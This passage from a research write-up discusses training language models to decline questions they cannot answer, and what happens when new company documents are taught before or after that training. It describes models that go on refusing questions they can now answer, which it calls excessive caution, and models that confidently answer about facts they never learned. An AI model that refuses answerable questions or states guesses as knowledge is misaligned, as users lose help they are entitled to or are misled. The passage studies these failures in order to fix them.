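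With four attempts per question instead of eight, the model more often failed to produce a right answer it was capable of giving, so training rewarded it for declining, and accuracy fell to 32.2%. Sixteen attempts worked no better than eight.

### Teaching a new subject afterwards

A company might start with a model already trained to decline questions it cannot answer, and then teach it the company's documents. The new facts would change which questions the model can answer, but the model might not adjust which ones it declines. Gao and colleagues did not test this. They asked their trained models biomedical questions without first teaching them any biomedicine. Chen and colleagues and Becker and colleagues did not test it either.

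The model may keep declining questions it can now answer. If it had learned to say "I don't know" to questions about pumps, it might still do so after storing the whole pump manual. On an accuracy test, this would look like a failure to learn, but a passage test like WikiProfile's would show that the model had stored the facts.

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers about new facts seems more likely to undo a model's abstention training than to preserve it. Llama-3.1-8B stopped declining to answer altogether after Pletenev and colleagues used an adapter to teach it just ten new facts. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, refusals in the training data had almost no effect when the other answers contained claims the model did not know. New facts are by definition unknown to the model, so training on them could have the same effect.

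A model that still declines questions on unfamiliar subjects could become worse at recognising gaps in its knowledge of the new subject. Zucchet and colleagues' small model became overconfident about people it had not seen in training as soon as it had learned facts about others. Similarly, a model trained on the manual for the invented Norvik P4 pump might confidently answer questions about a P5 that the manual never mentions. The biomedical results do not rule this out, because Llama had learned biomedicine during its original training, not in a short course of further training on similar names.

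Teaching the subject first and abstention afterwards would probably be safer. The model's attempts during KARL training would then reflect its new knowledge, provided the questions covered the new subject. These should include questions about facts in the documents and plausible ones that the documents do not answer.

But this order can also fail if the model stops declining to answer while it learns the subject. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers throughout the first stage, Llama stopped declining completely. The second stage could not restore refusals because the model never produced one for training to reward, and wrong answers stayed at 44.5%. A company with such a model would probably need to fine-tune it on some refusal examples before starting KARL.

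Researchers could test which order works better by giving two copies of a model the same abstention training and the same half of a document collection, in opposite orders. They would then ask both copies about the studied half, the unstudied half, and facts the model had learned before either kind of training. More refusals on the studied half would show excessive caution, and more false answers on the unstudied half would show that learning the subject had made the model guess.
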